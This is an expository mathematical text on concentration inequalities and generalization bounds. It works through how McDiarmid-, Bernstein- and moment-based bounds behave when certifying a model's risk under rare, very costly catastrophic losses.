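McDiarmid's inequality uses the largest change that one example can cause, even if such a change can happen only on a small set of exceptions, as *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (2013) points out. *Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds* (2016) lists this as one of the inequality's two main limitations. The other is that it fails for unbounded functions.

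A standard example is the number of triangles in a random network. With 1,000 nodes and a 10% chance of a link between any two, adding a link can create up to 998 triangles but typically creates about ten. The chance that any link in the network could affect more than 40 triangles is below one in 100,000.

In 2002 Samuel Kutin extended McDiarmid's inequality to functions whose value usually changes by at most a small amount when one example is replaced, and always by at most a larger amount. For *strongly difference-bounded* functions, the small limit holds for every replacement, starting from any sample outside a rare bad set. For *weakly difference-bounded* functions, it only has to hold for most random replacements. Both bounds still depend on the larger limit and become uninformative when it is very large.

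Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, removes the larger limit altogether. Call the distance between two samples the sum of cᵢ over the cases in which they differ. Suppose f differs between any two good samples by at most their distance, and let η be the probability of a bad sample, m the expected value of f given a good sample, and C the sum of all the cᵢ. Then

P(f ≥ m + ηC + ε) ≤ η + exp(−2ε²/Σcᵢ²),

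however large f may be on bad samples.

The proof replaces f with a function g. For any sample x, g(x) is the smallest value of f(y) plus the distance from x to y, over all good samples y. If x is good, g(x) is at most f(x), because y can be x itself, and the assumption on f means g(x) can't be lower, so g and f agree on good samples. By the triangle inequality, replacing case i changes g by at most cᵢ on every sample, good or bad, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to g. The mean of g is at most m + ηC, because some good sample has f no higher than m and every sample is within distance C of that one. If f exceeds the threshold, either the sample is bad, which has probability η, or g exceeds the threshold too.

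The bound is centred on m because f may not concentrate around its overall mean. Combes gives the example of n fair coins where f is 2ⁿ if every coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. The mean of f is 1, but f is almost always 0. Similarly, a rare catastrophe with a huge cost can raise the expected loss far above the average loss in most samples.

### "No catastrophe in the sample" as the good set

We start with a single fixed model and call a sample good if it contains no catastrophe. On good samples, replacing one case with another harmless one changes the average loss by at most 1/n instead of M/n. Without the bad samples, the margin would be about 0.004 instead of 38.7.

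But the bad samples are too common. If one case in a million is a catastrophe, a sample of 100,000 contains at least one with probability η = 0.095. This is above δ = 0.05, so no choice of ε gives a 95% certificate. Collecting more data raises η further, to 0.63 with a million cases. To keep η below half of δ with 100,000 cases, the catastrophe rate would have to be below about one in four million, but the clean record only shows that it is below 3 in 100,000.

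Even when η is small enough, the bound applies to the mean without catastrophes, so the operator has to add back their expected cost, which is pM = 0.01 if their probability p is one in a million. For functions whose absolute value never exceeds F, Combes limits the difference between the two means to 2ηF, but here that is about 1,900, so it is better to bound p by counting catastrophes.

This leads back to the two-part certificate, whose ordinary part has a range of 1 on every sample and so needs no good set. Even if we use the clean samples as the good set, we don't need Combes's extension argument. Whether one case is harmless doesn't depend on the others, so the cases remain independent when we condition on a clean sample, and McDiarmid's inequality applies directly. For most other good sets, conditioning makes the cases dependent.

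For a trained model, a sample is good only if none of the models that training might return would cause a catastrophe on any case in it. If 1% of cases would lead at least one of these models to cause a catastrophe, a sample of 100,000 contains about 1,000 such cases, so good samples practically never occur.

*On the method of typical bounded differences* (Warnke, 2012) keeps the bound centred on the true mean. Let c be the typical change and d the worst possible one. The user picks a weight w between 0 and 1, and the inequality uses c + w(d − c) as the change for each case. In return, the probability of failure can rise by up to n/w times the probability of a bad sample. This works for the triangles because bad networks become exponentially rare as networks grow. In the running example, w has to be about 1/10,000 to cancel the effect of M, so n/w is about a billion. The good set also doesn't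 meet the inequality's condition, since replacing one example can put a catastrophe into any clean sample.

Another of Warnke's theorems allows for this by considering only replacements between harmless values. It adds a correction equal to the largest possible change in f, over all pairs of samples, times the probability of a bad sample. For the average loss, the correction is 10,000 × 0.095, or about 950, while the true difference it accounts for is 0.01. Warnke drops the correction when bad values can only raise f. For a certificate, f is the risk minus the empirical risk, and a catastrophe in the sample lowers f, so this condition fails.

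### Inputs that seldom vary

Warnke also proves a Bernstein-type version of McDiarmid's inequality, which is more useful for rare hazards. Suppose each case takes one particular value with probability at least 1 − h, and replacing a case changes f by at most c. Then

P(f ≥ E[f] + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²/(2nhc² + 2cε/3)).

The proof is again a martingale argument, but each step now has variance at most hc², because a case that takes its usual value carries little information. In *Limitations of Local Quantum Algorithms on Random Max-k-XOR and Beyond*, Chou, Love and colleagues (2022) prove a similar two-sided inequality with about twice the variance term. They use it to show that certain quantum algorithms perform almost equally well on nearly all random instances of a problem.

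Ordinary losses vary in every case, so the developer first has to separate them from the catastrophe part of the loss. Let f be the largest gap over the class for the catastrophe part alone. This part is zero for every model on a case that is not a hazard, so all such cases count as the same value. With c = M/n, the deviation term falls from 38.7 to 7.8 if hazards make up 1% of cases, and to 0.88 if they make up one case in 10,000. The developer still has to add the complexity term E[f].

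The inequality requires a limit on h, but h is often easier to estimate than the catastrophe rate. If people can recognize a hazard without knowing which model will face it, they can count the hazards in the sample. Finding 1,000 among 100,000 cases, for example, limits h to about 1.05% at 95% confidence. When hazards are extremely rare, the limit on h is enough by itself, because no model can cause catastrophes more often than hazards occur. If h is at most one in a million, the expected loss from catastrophes is at most 0.01 for every model in the class. Other extensions, such as those in *Concentration inequalities under sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential conditions* (Maurer and Pontil, 2021), replace the largest change with a measure of how quickly large changes become rare.

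## Choosing among models by average loss and variance

The union bound for a finite list of models works with the empirical Bernstein bound as well as with Hoeffding's inequality. Maurer and Pontil give the result for K models fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

risk ≤ empirical risk + √(2V̂ ln(2K/δ)/n) + 7M ln(2K/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V̂ is that model's own sample variance. In the running example with a million models, the margin for a model with no catastrophes is about 4.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives 92 for the same list, and counting catastrophes limits their expected loss to 1.68.

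For infinite classes of models, Maurer and Pontil replace K with the number of models that can be distinguished using 2n cases at a resolution of 1/n of the range, and the constants get worse. If that number were also a million, the margin would be about 29.

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every model on the list, so the model with the lowest average loss also has the lowest certificate. The empirical Bernstein margin grows with the variance of a model's losses, so a model with a slightly higher average loss and a much smaller variance can have the lower certificate.

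### Sample variance penalization

The range term in the bound is the same for all models. The model with the lowest certificate is therefore the one that minimizes

empirical risk + λ√(V̂/n), with λ = √(2 ln(2K/δ)).

Maurer and Pontil call this rule *sample variance penalization* and let the user choose λ. Setting λ to zero gives *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the model with the lowest average loss. For a million models and δ = 0.05, the formula gives λ = 5.9.

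If a model causes k catastrophes in the sample, they add kM/n to its average loss and about λ√k · M/n to its penalty. In the running example, one catastrophe adds 0.1 to the average and 0.59 to the penalty, so it counts almost seven times as much as under empirical risk minimization. Ten catastrophes add 1.0 to the average and 1.9 to the penalty, so each counts about three times as much as under empirical risk minimization.

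To judge such a rule, theorists use the *excess risk*, which is the chosen model's risk minus the lowest risk on the list. The proof for sample variance penalization has three steps. The bound above limits the chosen model's risk by its penalized average plus the range term. By the rule, that penalized average is no higher than the best model's. Finally, the best model's sample average and sample variance are unlikely to be far above their true values. With V* for the best model's true variance, this gives

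excess risk ≤ √(8V* ln(6K/δ)/n) + 14M ln(6K/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

with 6K in place of 2K in λ as well. If the best model has no variance, only the second term remains, and it shrinks as 1/n. In the running example that term is 8.7. The result is also not a certificate, because nobody knows the best model's risk.

### A case where the penalty helps

Maurer and Pontil compare two models with losses between 0 and 1. The first always has a loss of 1/2. The second has a loss of either 0 or 1, with a slightly higher mean of 1/2 + ε. Empirical risk minimization picks the second model whenever its sample average falls below 1/2.

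The standard deviation of that average is about 1/(2√n). With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.005, the coin-like model's true mean is one standard deviation above 1/2, so empirical risk minimization picks it about 16% of the time. Halving ε and using four times as many cases leaves this probability unchanged. So for every n, the rule has a fair chance of an excess risk of ε for some ε of order 1/√n. Maurer and Pontil prove that for n ≥ 1/ε² the probability of the wrong choice is at least exp(−8nε²), so no guarantee on the rule's excess risk can shrink faster than 1/√n.

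For two models and δ = 0.05, λ is about 3. The coin-like model is now chosen only if its average loss is three standard deviations below 1/2, which happens in fewer than one in 20,000 samples. Since the better model has no variance, the general bound on excess risk is of order 1/n.

The advantage is measured at the worst ε for each n. For any fixed ε, both rules soon pick the right model almost every time as n grows. The penalty also makes the coin-like model less likely to be picked when it is the better one. If its mean loss is 0.495, then with 10,000 cases empirical risk minimization picks it 84% of the time, and sample variance penalization only about 2.5% of the time.

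Maurer and Pontil also ran a simulation with 500 models. Each model's loss was either a − b or a + b, with equal probability. For each model, they drew a uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75 and b uniformly between 0 and 0.25. They compared choosing by average loss alone (λ = 0) with sample variance penalization (λ = 2.5) on samples of 10 to 500 cases, and averaged the true risk of the chosen model over 10,000 random problems. Penalizing variance consistently gave lower excess risk, but the improvement was small compared with the best models' risk of about 0.25. Because the simulation drew a and b independently, low-risk models were no more variable than others.

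They suggest another use in *sample compression*, where the developer trains a model on each small subset of the data and tests it on the remaining cases. The list is then long because it has one model for every possible subset. With subsets of ten cases from the 100,000 in the running example, the margin is about 24.

### When the better model has the higher variance

The rule does worse if better models have larger variances, which is quite natural when catastrophes are rare. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge this weakness but call the situation somewhat unnatural. For example, suppose model A always has a loss of 0.30, while model B has an average ordinary loss of 0.05 and causes one catastrophe, with a loss of 10,000, in 100,000 cases. B's risk is 0.15, half of A's, but its standard deviation is 32 and A's is zero.

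With 100,000 cases, empirical risk minimization picks B unless the sample contains three or more catastrophes, so it makes the better choice 92% of the time. Sample variance penalization with λ = 3 or more picks A if the sample contains even one catastrophe, so it picks B only 37% of the time. At M = 10,000, choosing A doubles the risk, though a developer might still prefer it because its performance is easier to certify.

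### Models with clean records

The rule fails in a more dangerous way when the sample contains no catastrophe. Suppose model C never causes one and has an average ordinary loss of 0.050. Model D's ordinary losses average 0.049 with the same standard deviation, but it causes one catastrophe in 100,000 cases, so its risk is 0.149. In 37% of samples, D causes no catastrophe. The two models' penalties are then about equal, and the rule usually chooses D because its average is lower. Raising λ doesn't help, since it multiplies two nearly equal standard deviations.

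A long list of models makes this problem worse, because more unsafe models have clean records by luck, and the variance penalty widens their lead over the rest. The certificate is still valid for whichever model the developer chooses, because the range term allows for missed catastrophes. But that term is the same for all models, so it doesn't help the developer choose between them.

### A convex alternative

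The penalized objective is also hard to minimize. Training is easiest when the objective is convex, because any local minimum is also a global one. An average of convex losses is convex, but the standard deviation of the loss usually isn't. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) gives the example of the loss |θ − X|, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of this loss has several local minima as θ varies.

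Their alternative comes from *distributionally robust optimization*, which minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in some set. They consider every way of reweighting the sample with nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1 and satisfy

Σ(nwᵢ − 1)² ≤ 2ρ.

The robust objective is the highest weighted average loss that such weights can produce. For any fixed weights, the weighted average is convex in the model's parameters, so the robust objective is also convex because it is a maximum of convex functions.

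This objective is closely related to the variance penalty. Moving weight between cases changes the average by Σ(wᵢ − 1/n)(Zᵢ − Z̄), where Zᵢ is the loss on case i and Z̄ is the average loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most √(2ρV̂/n), where V̂ is the variance computed by dividing by n. The change reaches this maximum when each weight changes in proportion to Zᵢ − Z̄, provided that no weight becomes negative. The robust objective then equals the average plus the variance penalty with λ = √(2ρ).

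In the running example with λ = 5.9, a single catastrophe in the sample gets a weight of 6.9/n instead of 1/n, which matches the earlier calculation. A catastrophe outside the sample gets no weight, however large ρ is, so the robust objective can't distinguish C from D either.

To train a model, Duchi and Namkoong find the worst weights for the current parameters, take a gradient step on the weighted loss, and repeat. In one simulation, they estimated 50 parameters from noisy data, with 1,200 repetitions per setting. With 100 cases and a noise level of 1, the average excess risk was 0.042 for empirical risk minimization and 0.0076 for the robust method. They describe the setting as favourable to their method, since the loss at the best parameters had zero variance. On real classification data, the robust method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones, which is encouraging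 for hazards that are rare but present in the sample.

Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee for the robust method has large constants. In an example they built to favour the method, its excess risk is at most 45 ln(n)/n with high probability, while empirical risk minimization has at least an 8.8% chance of an excess risk of 1/√n. The robust method's limit is below 1/√n only when n, the number of cases, is at least about 330,000. In the running example with a million models, the range term in their bound is about 61. A developer with a finite list of models can train with the robust objective and still use Maurer and Pontil's certificate, whose margin is 4.1.

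### The Bernstein condition and fast rates

Empirical risk minimization can also have an excess risk that shrinks faster than 1/√n, if nearly optimal models behave much like the best one. Let f* be the model with the lowest risk, and let a model's excess loss on a case be its loss minus the loss of f*. The *Bernstein condition* requires constants B and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that every model in the class satisfies

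E[(excess loss)²] ≤ B · (excess risk)^β.

When β is positive, a model whose risk is close to that of f* must also have nearly the same loss as f* on most cases.

van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, explains how this speeds up learning. The chosen model has the lowest average loss on the sample, so its average excess loss there is at most zero. Its true excess risk Δ therefore cannot be larger than the amount by which the sample understates it. For K models with losses between 0 and M, write L = ln(K/δ)/n. Bernstein's inequality limits the understatement to √(2vL) + 2ML/3, where v is the variance of the chosen model's excess loss. The Bernstein condition limits v to BΔ^β, so

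Δ ≤ √(2BLΔ^β) + 2ML/3.

Δ is on both sides of the inequality, so a small excess risk implies a small variance, which implies an even smaller excess risk. Solving for Δ gives a value of order (BL)^(1/(2−β)) + ML. Δ shrinks as 1/√n when β = 0 and as 1/n when β = 1, which theorists call a *fast rate*.

The *Tsybakov margin condition* is an older version for classification with two labels, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Let π(x) be the probability that a case with features x has label 1. The condition says that few cases are close to a coin toss:

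P(|π(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^q for every t > 0.

The best possible classifier picks the more likely label. If another classifier disagrees with it on a case x, the expected loss there rises by 2|π(x) − 1/2|. Cases where π(x) is within t of 1/2 have probability at most Ct^q, and disagreements on all other cases have probability at most Δ/(2t), because each adds more than 2t to the expected loss. The total probability of disagreement is therefore at most Ct^q + Δ/(2t), and choosing t = Δ^(1/(1+q)) makes this bound a constant times Δ^(q/(1+q)). The squared excess loss is 1 when the classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise, so the Bernstein condition holds with β = q/(1 + q). Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) note in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* that the margin condition also requires the best possible classifier to be in the class.

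| Margin exponent q | β | Excess risk shrinks as | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/√n | 100 times as much |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/n^(2/3) | 32 times as much |
| no limit | 1 | 1/n | 10 times as much |

### The fast rate still depends on M

Suppose the class contains a perfect model, which has zero loss in every case. Another model's excess loss is then simply its loss Z. Since Z lies between 0 and M, Z² is at most MZ, so

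E[Z²] ≤ M · E[Z].

The Bernstein condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = M. If a model causes catastrophes at rate p and otherwise has no loss, both sides of the condition equal pM², so no smaller constant works. The resulting excess risk is of order M ln(K/δ)/n. For a million models in the running example, M ln(K/δ)/n is 1.68, the same as the limit from counting catastrophes. At M = 1,000,000 it would be 168. The rate is fast in n, but it grows in proportion to M, as the zero-catastrophe limit does.

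Van Erven and colleagues propose a one-sided alternative, the *central condition*, partly because the Bernstein condition also penalizes models that are much worse than f* and easy to rule out. The central condition requires some η > 0 for which the expected value of exp(−η · excess loss) is at most 1 for every model. If one of the models is perfect, excess losses are never negative, so the condition holds for any η and does not involve M. But M remains in the risk bound, because the developer must still multiply the limit on the catastrophe rate by M.

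When no model is perfect, the constant can be much larger than M. Suppose model A again has a constant loss of 0.30, while model B has a loss of 0.05 on ordinary cases and 2.6 catastrophes per 100,000 cases. B's risk is 0.31, so its excess risk over A is 0.01, but its expected squared excess loss is about 2,600. With β = 1, the constant would have to be at least 260,000, or 26 times M.

Duchi and Namkoong point out that standard bounds for empirical risk minimization replace the best model's variance with M times its risk, while their guarantee uses the variance itself. If the best model in the running example has a risk of 0.05 and a variance of 0.04, M times its risk is 500. For a million models, using the variance instead reduces the square-root term from about 0.4 to 0.004, ignoring constants. Both guarantees also have a term of order M ln(K/δ)/n, so this reduction makes little difference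 at n = 100,000.

### When the conditions hold

For bounded losses, the Bernstein condition always holds with β = 0 and a large enough B, but β = 0 gives only the slow rate. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) lists several cases with β = 1. One is a class that contains a perfect model. Another is classification in which every label has the same probability ν < 1/2 of being wrong, provided the class contains the correct classifier. A model that disagrees with this classifier on a fraction r of cases has an excess risk of (1 − 2ν)r, so B is 1/(1 − 2ν).

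Losses with enough curvature, such as squared error, can also satisfy the condition, but a yes/no catastrophe loss has no such curvature. Van der Laan shows that, for squared error and a convex class of models, the excess risk is at least the average squared distance between a model's predictions and those of f*. If outcomes and predictions all lie in an interval of length ℓ, the largest loss is M = ℓ², and the squared excess loss is at most 4M times the squared distance. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = 4M, so B is again proportional to the range of the loss.

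The condition fails for every positive β if two models tie for the lowest risk but make different mistakes, because their excess risk is zero while the squared difference between their losses is positive. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, improving on the slow rate is possible essentially if and only if every sequence of models whose risk approaches the minimum also has losses that approach those of f*. This is a strong requirement for neural networks, since networks trained from different random starting points can have similar average losses and make different mistakes.

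Developers can seldom check any of this from data. The Bernstein condition depends on f*, which they don't know, and it must hold for every model in the class under the true distribution. A perfect model and one that causes a catastrophe in 1 of every 100,000 cases can have identical observed losses if the second causes no catastrophe in the data. The observed excess losses are then all zero, which is consistent with any B, even though the true constant is at least M.

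Using the margin condition requires knowing how often π(x) is close to 1/2. One way to estimate π(x) is to average the labels of nearby cases. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, the error bound for such an estimate depends on nh^d, where n is the number of cases, h is the size of the neighbourhood and d is the number of features. With n = 100,000, h = 1/2 and d = 20, nh^d is about 0.1, so the bound barely constrains π(x) at any particular point.

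## Replacing the range with tail norms or a second moment

Some losses, such as squared errors and insurance claims, have no largest possible value, so a bound that uses the range does not apply to them. Theorists often replace the range with a number that measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. This looks promising for catastrophes too, since a catastrophe that almost never happens accounts for nearly all of the range.

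To see how much it helps, suppose the operator somehow knew that one case in a million ends in catastrophe. Ordinary losses make little difference here, so we can set them to zero. The loss is 10,000 with probability p = 0.000001 and 0 otherwise, so the risk is 0.01.

### Sub-Gaussian losses

The range enters Hoeffding's proof only through his lemma, so any loss that satisfies a similar inequality gets a similar bound. A loss X with mean μ is *sub-Gaussian* with constant s if

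E[exp(t(X − μ))] ≤ exp(s²t²/2) for every t, positive or negative.

A normal distribution with standard deviation s satisfies this with equality. The rest of Hoeffding's proof carries over and gives

risk ≤ empirical risk + s√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a loss with range M, Hoeffding's lemma gives s = M/2, or 5,000 here, so the margin is again 38.7. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), no smaller constant works for every loss on that range. This is because s can't be below the standard deviation, which can be as high as M/2.

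A smaller constant can still work for a particular loss. In 1998 Kearns and Saul found the smallest one for a loss with two possible values. In the form given by *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017), multiplied by M² for a loss of 0 or M, it is

s² = M²(1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

*On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) gives a rigorous proof of the inequality and shows that, for each p, it is exact at some t. When p is one in a million, s is about 1,900 and the margin is 14.7.

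That is less than half of Hoeffding's margin but still about 1,500 times the risk. The constant shrinks only with the logarithm of 1/p, so p would have to be about 10^(−1,301) to bring the margin down to 1 at n = 100,000. The operator also has to know p to use the formula, and anyone who knows p can multiply it by M to get the risk, 0.01, without running a test. Using the clean record's upper limit on p, 3 in 100,000, gives a margin of about 17, while multiplying the same limit by M gives 0.30.

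*Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) identifies the value of t that makes the constant so large. At that value, multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(tX) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 swaps the probabilities of the two outcomes, so that all but one case in a million is a catastrophe. The definition covers every t, so s has to be large enough for this one too.

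### Two tail norms

Theorists often describe tails with norms instead. The *sub-Gaussian norm* of X is the smallest K for which E[exp(X²/K²)] ≤ 2. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) lists this condition among several equivalent definitions of sub-Gaussian variables. The *sub-exponential norm* is the smallest K for which E[exp(|X|/K)] ≤ 2, and a variable is *sub-exponential* if this norm is finite. Its exponential moments satisfy an inequality like the sub-Gaussian one, but only for t close to zero. This allows heavier tails, such as those of the exponential and Poisson distributions.

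For the catastrophe loss, the first condition is

1 − p + p · exp(M²/K²) ≤ 2.

Solving for K gives M/√ln(1 + 1/p), which is about M/√ln(1/p) when p is small. The same calculation gives a sub-exponential norm of about M/ln(1/p). The table uses M = 10,000.

| Catastrophe rate p | Risk | Sub-Gaussian norm | Sub-exponential norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 10 | 3,800 | 1,450 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 2,700 | 720 |
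| 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 2,200 | 480 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00000001 | 1,900 | 360 |

From the first row to the last, the risk falls by a factor of a billion, but the sub-Gaussian norm falls by a factor of only two and the sub-exponential norm by a factor of only four. Both norms still grow in proportion to M.

The saving is also small for losses that take more than two values. In *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-type Concentration Inequalities*, Maurer and Pontil (2021) consider any mean-zero variable between −1 and 1 whose absolute value exceeds ε with probability at most ε. They prove that its sub-exponential norm is at most 2/(e ln(1/ε)). Their definition of the norm differs from the one above by a constant factor.

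A logarithmic improvement can be useful when many variables must be estimated at once. If ε is e^(−d), the norm is of order 1/d, and Maurer and Pontil note that a sample of order d is enough to estimate e^d such variables together. The norms also help when each recorded loss is an average of N independent trials, because its sub-Gaussian norm is of order 1/√N even though its range may still be 1.

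### McDiarmid's inequality with norms

McDiarmid's inequality uses the largest change that replacing one case can cause. In *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, Aryeh Kontorovich replaces this with a typical change. Suppose there is a distance between cases, and replacing one case changes the function f by at most the distance between the old case and the new one. Draw two cases at random, give their distance a random sign, and find the smallest sub-Gaussian constant of the result. Kontorovich calls this the *sub-Gaussian diameter*, Δ, and proves that

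P(f ≥ E[f] + ε) ≤ exp(−ε²/(2ΣΔᵢ²)).

Like McDiarmid's, the proof reveals the cases one at a time, but it compares each step with the random signed distance instead of the largest distance. Δ never exceeds the largest distance, and it can be finite even when distances have no upper limit, as with normally distributed data. When Δ equals the largest distance, Kontorovich's margin is twice McDiarmid's. For the average loss in the example, Δ is about 1,900/n and the margin is again 14.7.

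In one of Kontorovich's examples, n cases each take a value x of ±1 or ±n, with probability proportional to exp(−x²). The average concentrates well despite the huge range. But at n = 100, a value of ±100 has a probability of around 10^(−4,300), so the example is little guide to events that happen once in a million cases.

Kontorovich also applies the result to trained models with unbounded losses. The training algorithm must be stable enough that moving any training or test case changes the loss by at most a constant times the distance moved. This rules out a loss that jumps from 0 to 10,000 when a case changes slightly, unless the constant is enormous.

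Maurer and Pontil fix every case but one and measure how f fluctuates as that case varies. For the average of n losses whose sub-exponential norm, after subtracting the mean, is K in their definition, one of their theorems gives

P(risk − empirical risk > ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(4e²K² + 2eKε)).

When ε is small, the first term in the denominator dominates and the bound falls like a normal tail, but when ε is large, the bound shrinks only exponentially in ε. In the example, K = 266 and the margin is 7.9. The same paper's sub-Gaussian theorem has a large constant, so it gives a margin of 59, which is worse than the one from Hoeffding's inequality.

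A third theorem uses a moment in the first term, much as Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, and keeps the norm in the second term. With the fourth moment, the margin is 2.5. Maurer and Pontil describe this inequality as new even for sums. It improves most on the second theorem when the variable is nearly constant, as it is here.

These theorems are meant for problems such as linear regression with unbounded data, where the loss has no maximum but changes gradually with the data. The bound for a whole class of models does not depend on the range of the loss there. The theorems are a poor fit for a catastrophe that depends on crossing some boundary, for the same reason as Kontorovich's stability condition.

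### A bound that ignores large losses in the sample

An upper bound on risk fails only when the sample average is too far below the risk. The sub-Gaussian definition also limits how far the average can be above the risk, which makes the sub-Gaussian constant much larger than the standard deviation when catastrophes are rare. The worst t in the Kearns–Saul calculation is positive, but an upper bound on risk uses only negative t. For negative t, the loss's standard deviation of 10 could replace the constant of 1,900.

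A catastrophe in the sample adds 0.1 to the average, which raises the certificate. The certificate can therefore be too low only when the sample has too few catastrophes.

This leads to a bound with no range term. If losses are never negative and E[X²] is finite, then

risk ≤ empirical risk + √(2E[X²] ln(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts from the fact that, for every u ≥ 0,

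e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2.

The two sides are equal at u = 0, and the right side minus the left has slope u − 1 + e^(−u), which is never negative. Put u = tX for some t > 0 and take expected values:

E[exp(−tX)] ≤ 1 − t · risk + t²E[X²]/2 ≤ exp(−t · risk + t²E[X²]/2).

The second step uses 1 + x ≤ e^x. However large X is, exp(−tX) lies between 0 and 1, so no maximum loss is necessary. Moving the risk to the left side gives

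E[exp(t(risk − X))] ≤ exp(t²E[X²]/2).

This has the same form as Hoeffding's lemma, with E[X²] in place of M²/4, and the rest of Hoeffding's proof carries over.

In the example, E[X²] = pM² = 100, and the margin is 0.077. The table compares this margin with the others, all at n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Quantity used | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer and Pontil | Sub-Gaussian norm | 59 |
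| Hoeffding | Range | 38.7 |
| Kearns and Saul | Best sub-Gaussian constant | 14.7 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Sub-exponential norm | 7.9 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Fourth moment and sub-exponential norm | 2.5 |
| One-sided bound | Second moment | 0.077 |

At a fixed p, every margin in the table grows in proportion to M.

The one-sided bound limits the risk only from above. If one case in a million is a catastrophe, 9.5% of samples of 100,000 contain at least one. Each of these samples has an average loss of at least 0.1, which is 0.09 above the risk. A lower limit on the risk with the same margin of 0.077 would therefore be wrong in 9.5% of samples rather than the intended 5%.

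A developer who wants to show that no model in a class is good enough needs a lower limit on the minimal risk in that class. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, derive such limits for losses with no maximum. The confidence of their lower limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a modest sample can show that a class is inadequate. But they must assume the loss has finite exponential moments, because a single huge loss can distort the lower limit.

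### Losses with infinite variance

Some losses have such heavy tails that even E[X²] is infinite. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, needs only a finite moment of some order r between 1 and 2. The proof above still works with u^r/r in place of u²/2, and the margin becomes

(E[X^r])^(1/r) · (r ln(1/δ)/((r − 1)n))^((r−1)/r).

At r = 2, this is the second-moment margin. With a lower r, the margin shrinks more slowly as n grows. At r = 1.5 it shrinks as n^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases.

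For the catastrophe loss, however, a lower r gives a smaller margin at n = 100,000. With the exact moments, the margin is 0.077 at r = 2, 0.045 at r = 1.5 and 0.017 at r = 1.1, and it approaches the risk, 0.01, as r approaches 1. The bound improves because the operator's assumption gets closer to what the bound is meant to establish, and at r = 1 the assumption would itself be a limit on the expected loss.

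Statisticians often handle heavy tails with robust estimators such as the median of means, which splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. This keeps a few extreme values from pulling the estimate up. Aminian's result shows that the ordinary average is enough for an upper bound on risk.

Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extend the result from averages to other functions of independent cases. The function f must have an upper limit. For each case, they measure how far f could rise if that case took its most favourable value and the others stayed the same. Let V be an upper limit on the sum, over all cases, of the expected r-th power of this possible rise, whatever the other cases are. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

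f ≤ E[f] + V^(1/r) · (r ln(1/δ)/(r − 1))^((r−1)/r).

Finite moments alone would give a weaker result, because one extreme case could then dominate f. The upper limit on f rules out extreme high values, which are the ones that matter here.

The usual proof for general functions reweights the sample distribution by exp(tf), measures its relative entropy from the original distribution, and integrates the result over t. Eshima and colleagues measure the relative entropy in the opposite direction. That relative entropy equals the logarithm of the exponential moment, so they don't need to integrate. For averages, they recover Aminian's constants.

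To cover trained models, let f be the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in a class. With the other n − 1 cases fixed, f is highest when the remaining case has no loss, and some model then attains that value or comes arbitrarily close to it. That model doesn't depend on the remaining case, so f can fall below its highest value by at most the model's loss on that case divided by n. This gives a uniform bound whose margin is the sum of Aminian's margin, computed with the largest r-th moment in the class, and twice the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random signs. Aminian's own uniform bound covers only finite lists of models.

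In the running example, this reduces the deviation term from 38.7 to 0.077 if E[X²] is at most 100 for *every* model in the class. But then no model in the class causes a catastrophe more than once in a million cases, so it hardly matters which one training selects. Eshima and colleagues also note that the moment condition doesn't make the complexity term small, or even finite.

### What the moment limit assumes about p

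A limit S on the second moment implies that p is at most S/M², and so that catastrophes cost at most S/M on average, much like the variance assumption considered earlier. Rewriting the one-sided margin shows how it combines this with the test:

√(2S ln(1/δ)/n) = √2 · √((S/M) · (M ln(1/δ)/n)).

The assumption alone gives a limit of S/M, and the clean test alone gives the zero-catastrophe limit, M ln(1/δ)/n. The margin is √2 times the geometric mean of these two limits, so it always exceeds the smaller one. With S = 100, the limits are 0.01 and 0.30, and the margin is 0.077. After a clean test, an operator who knows M would do better to compute both limits and use the lower one.

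The operator could also get S from the data. If half of δ is used to bound the catastrophe rate, S is about 3,700 and the margin is 0.52. Adding back the ordinary losses gives a valid distribution-free certificate of about 0.57, compared with 0.36 from the two-part method.

The one-sided bound is much more useful when nobody knows the largest loss. Suppose the operator can justify S = 100 from physical limits or long records, but can't limit the size of a single catastrophe. A system that causes a loss of about 1,830 in 3 of every 100,000 cases has a risk of 0.055. It satisfies the limit on S and has a 5% chance of completing the test without a catastrophe. The two-system argument shows that no valid method that always gives the same answer for the same record can give a bound below 0.055 after a test with no losses. The one-sided bound is 0.077, within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

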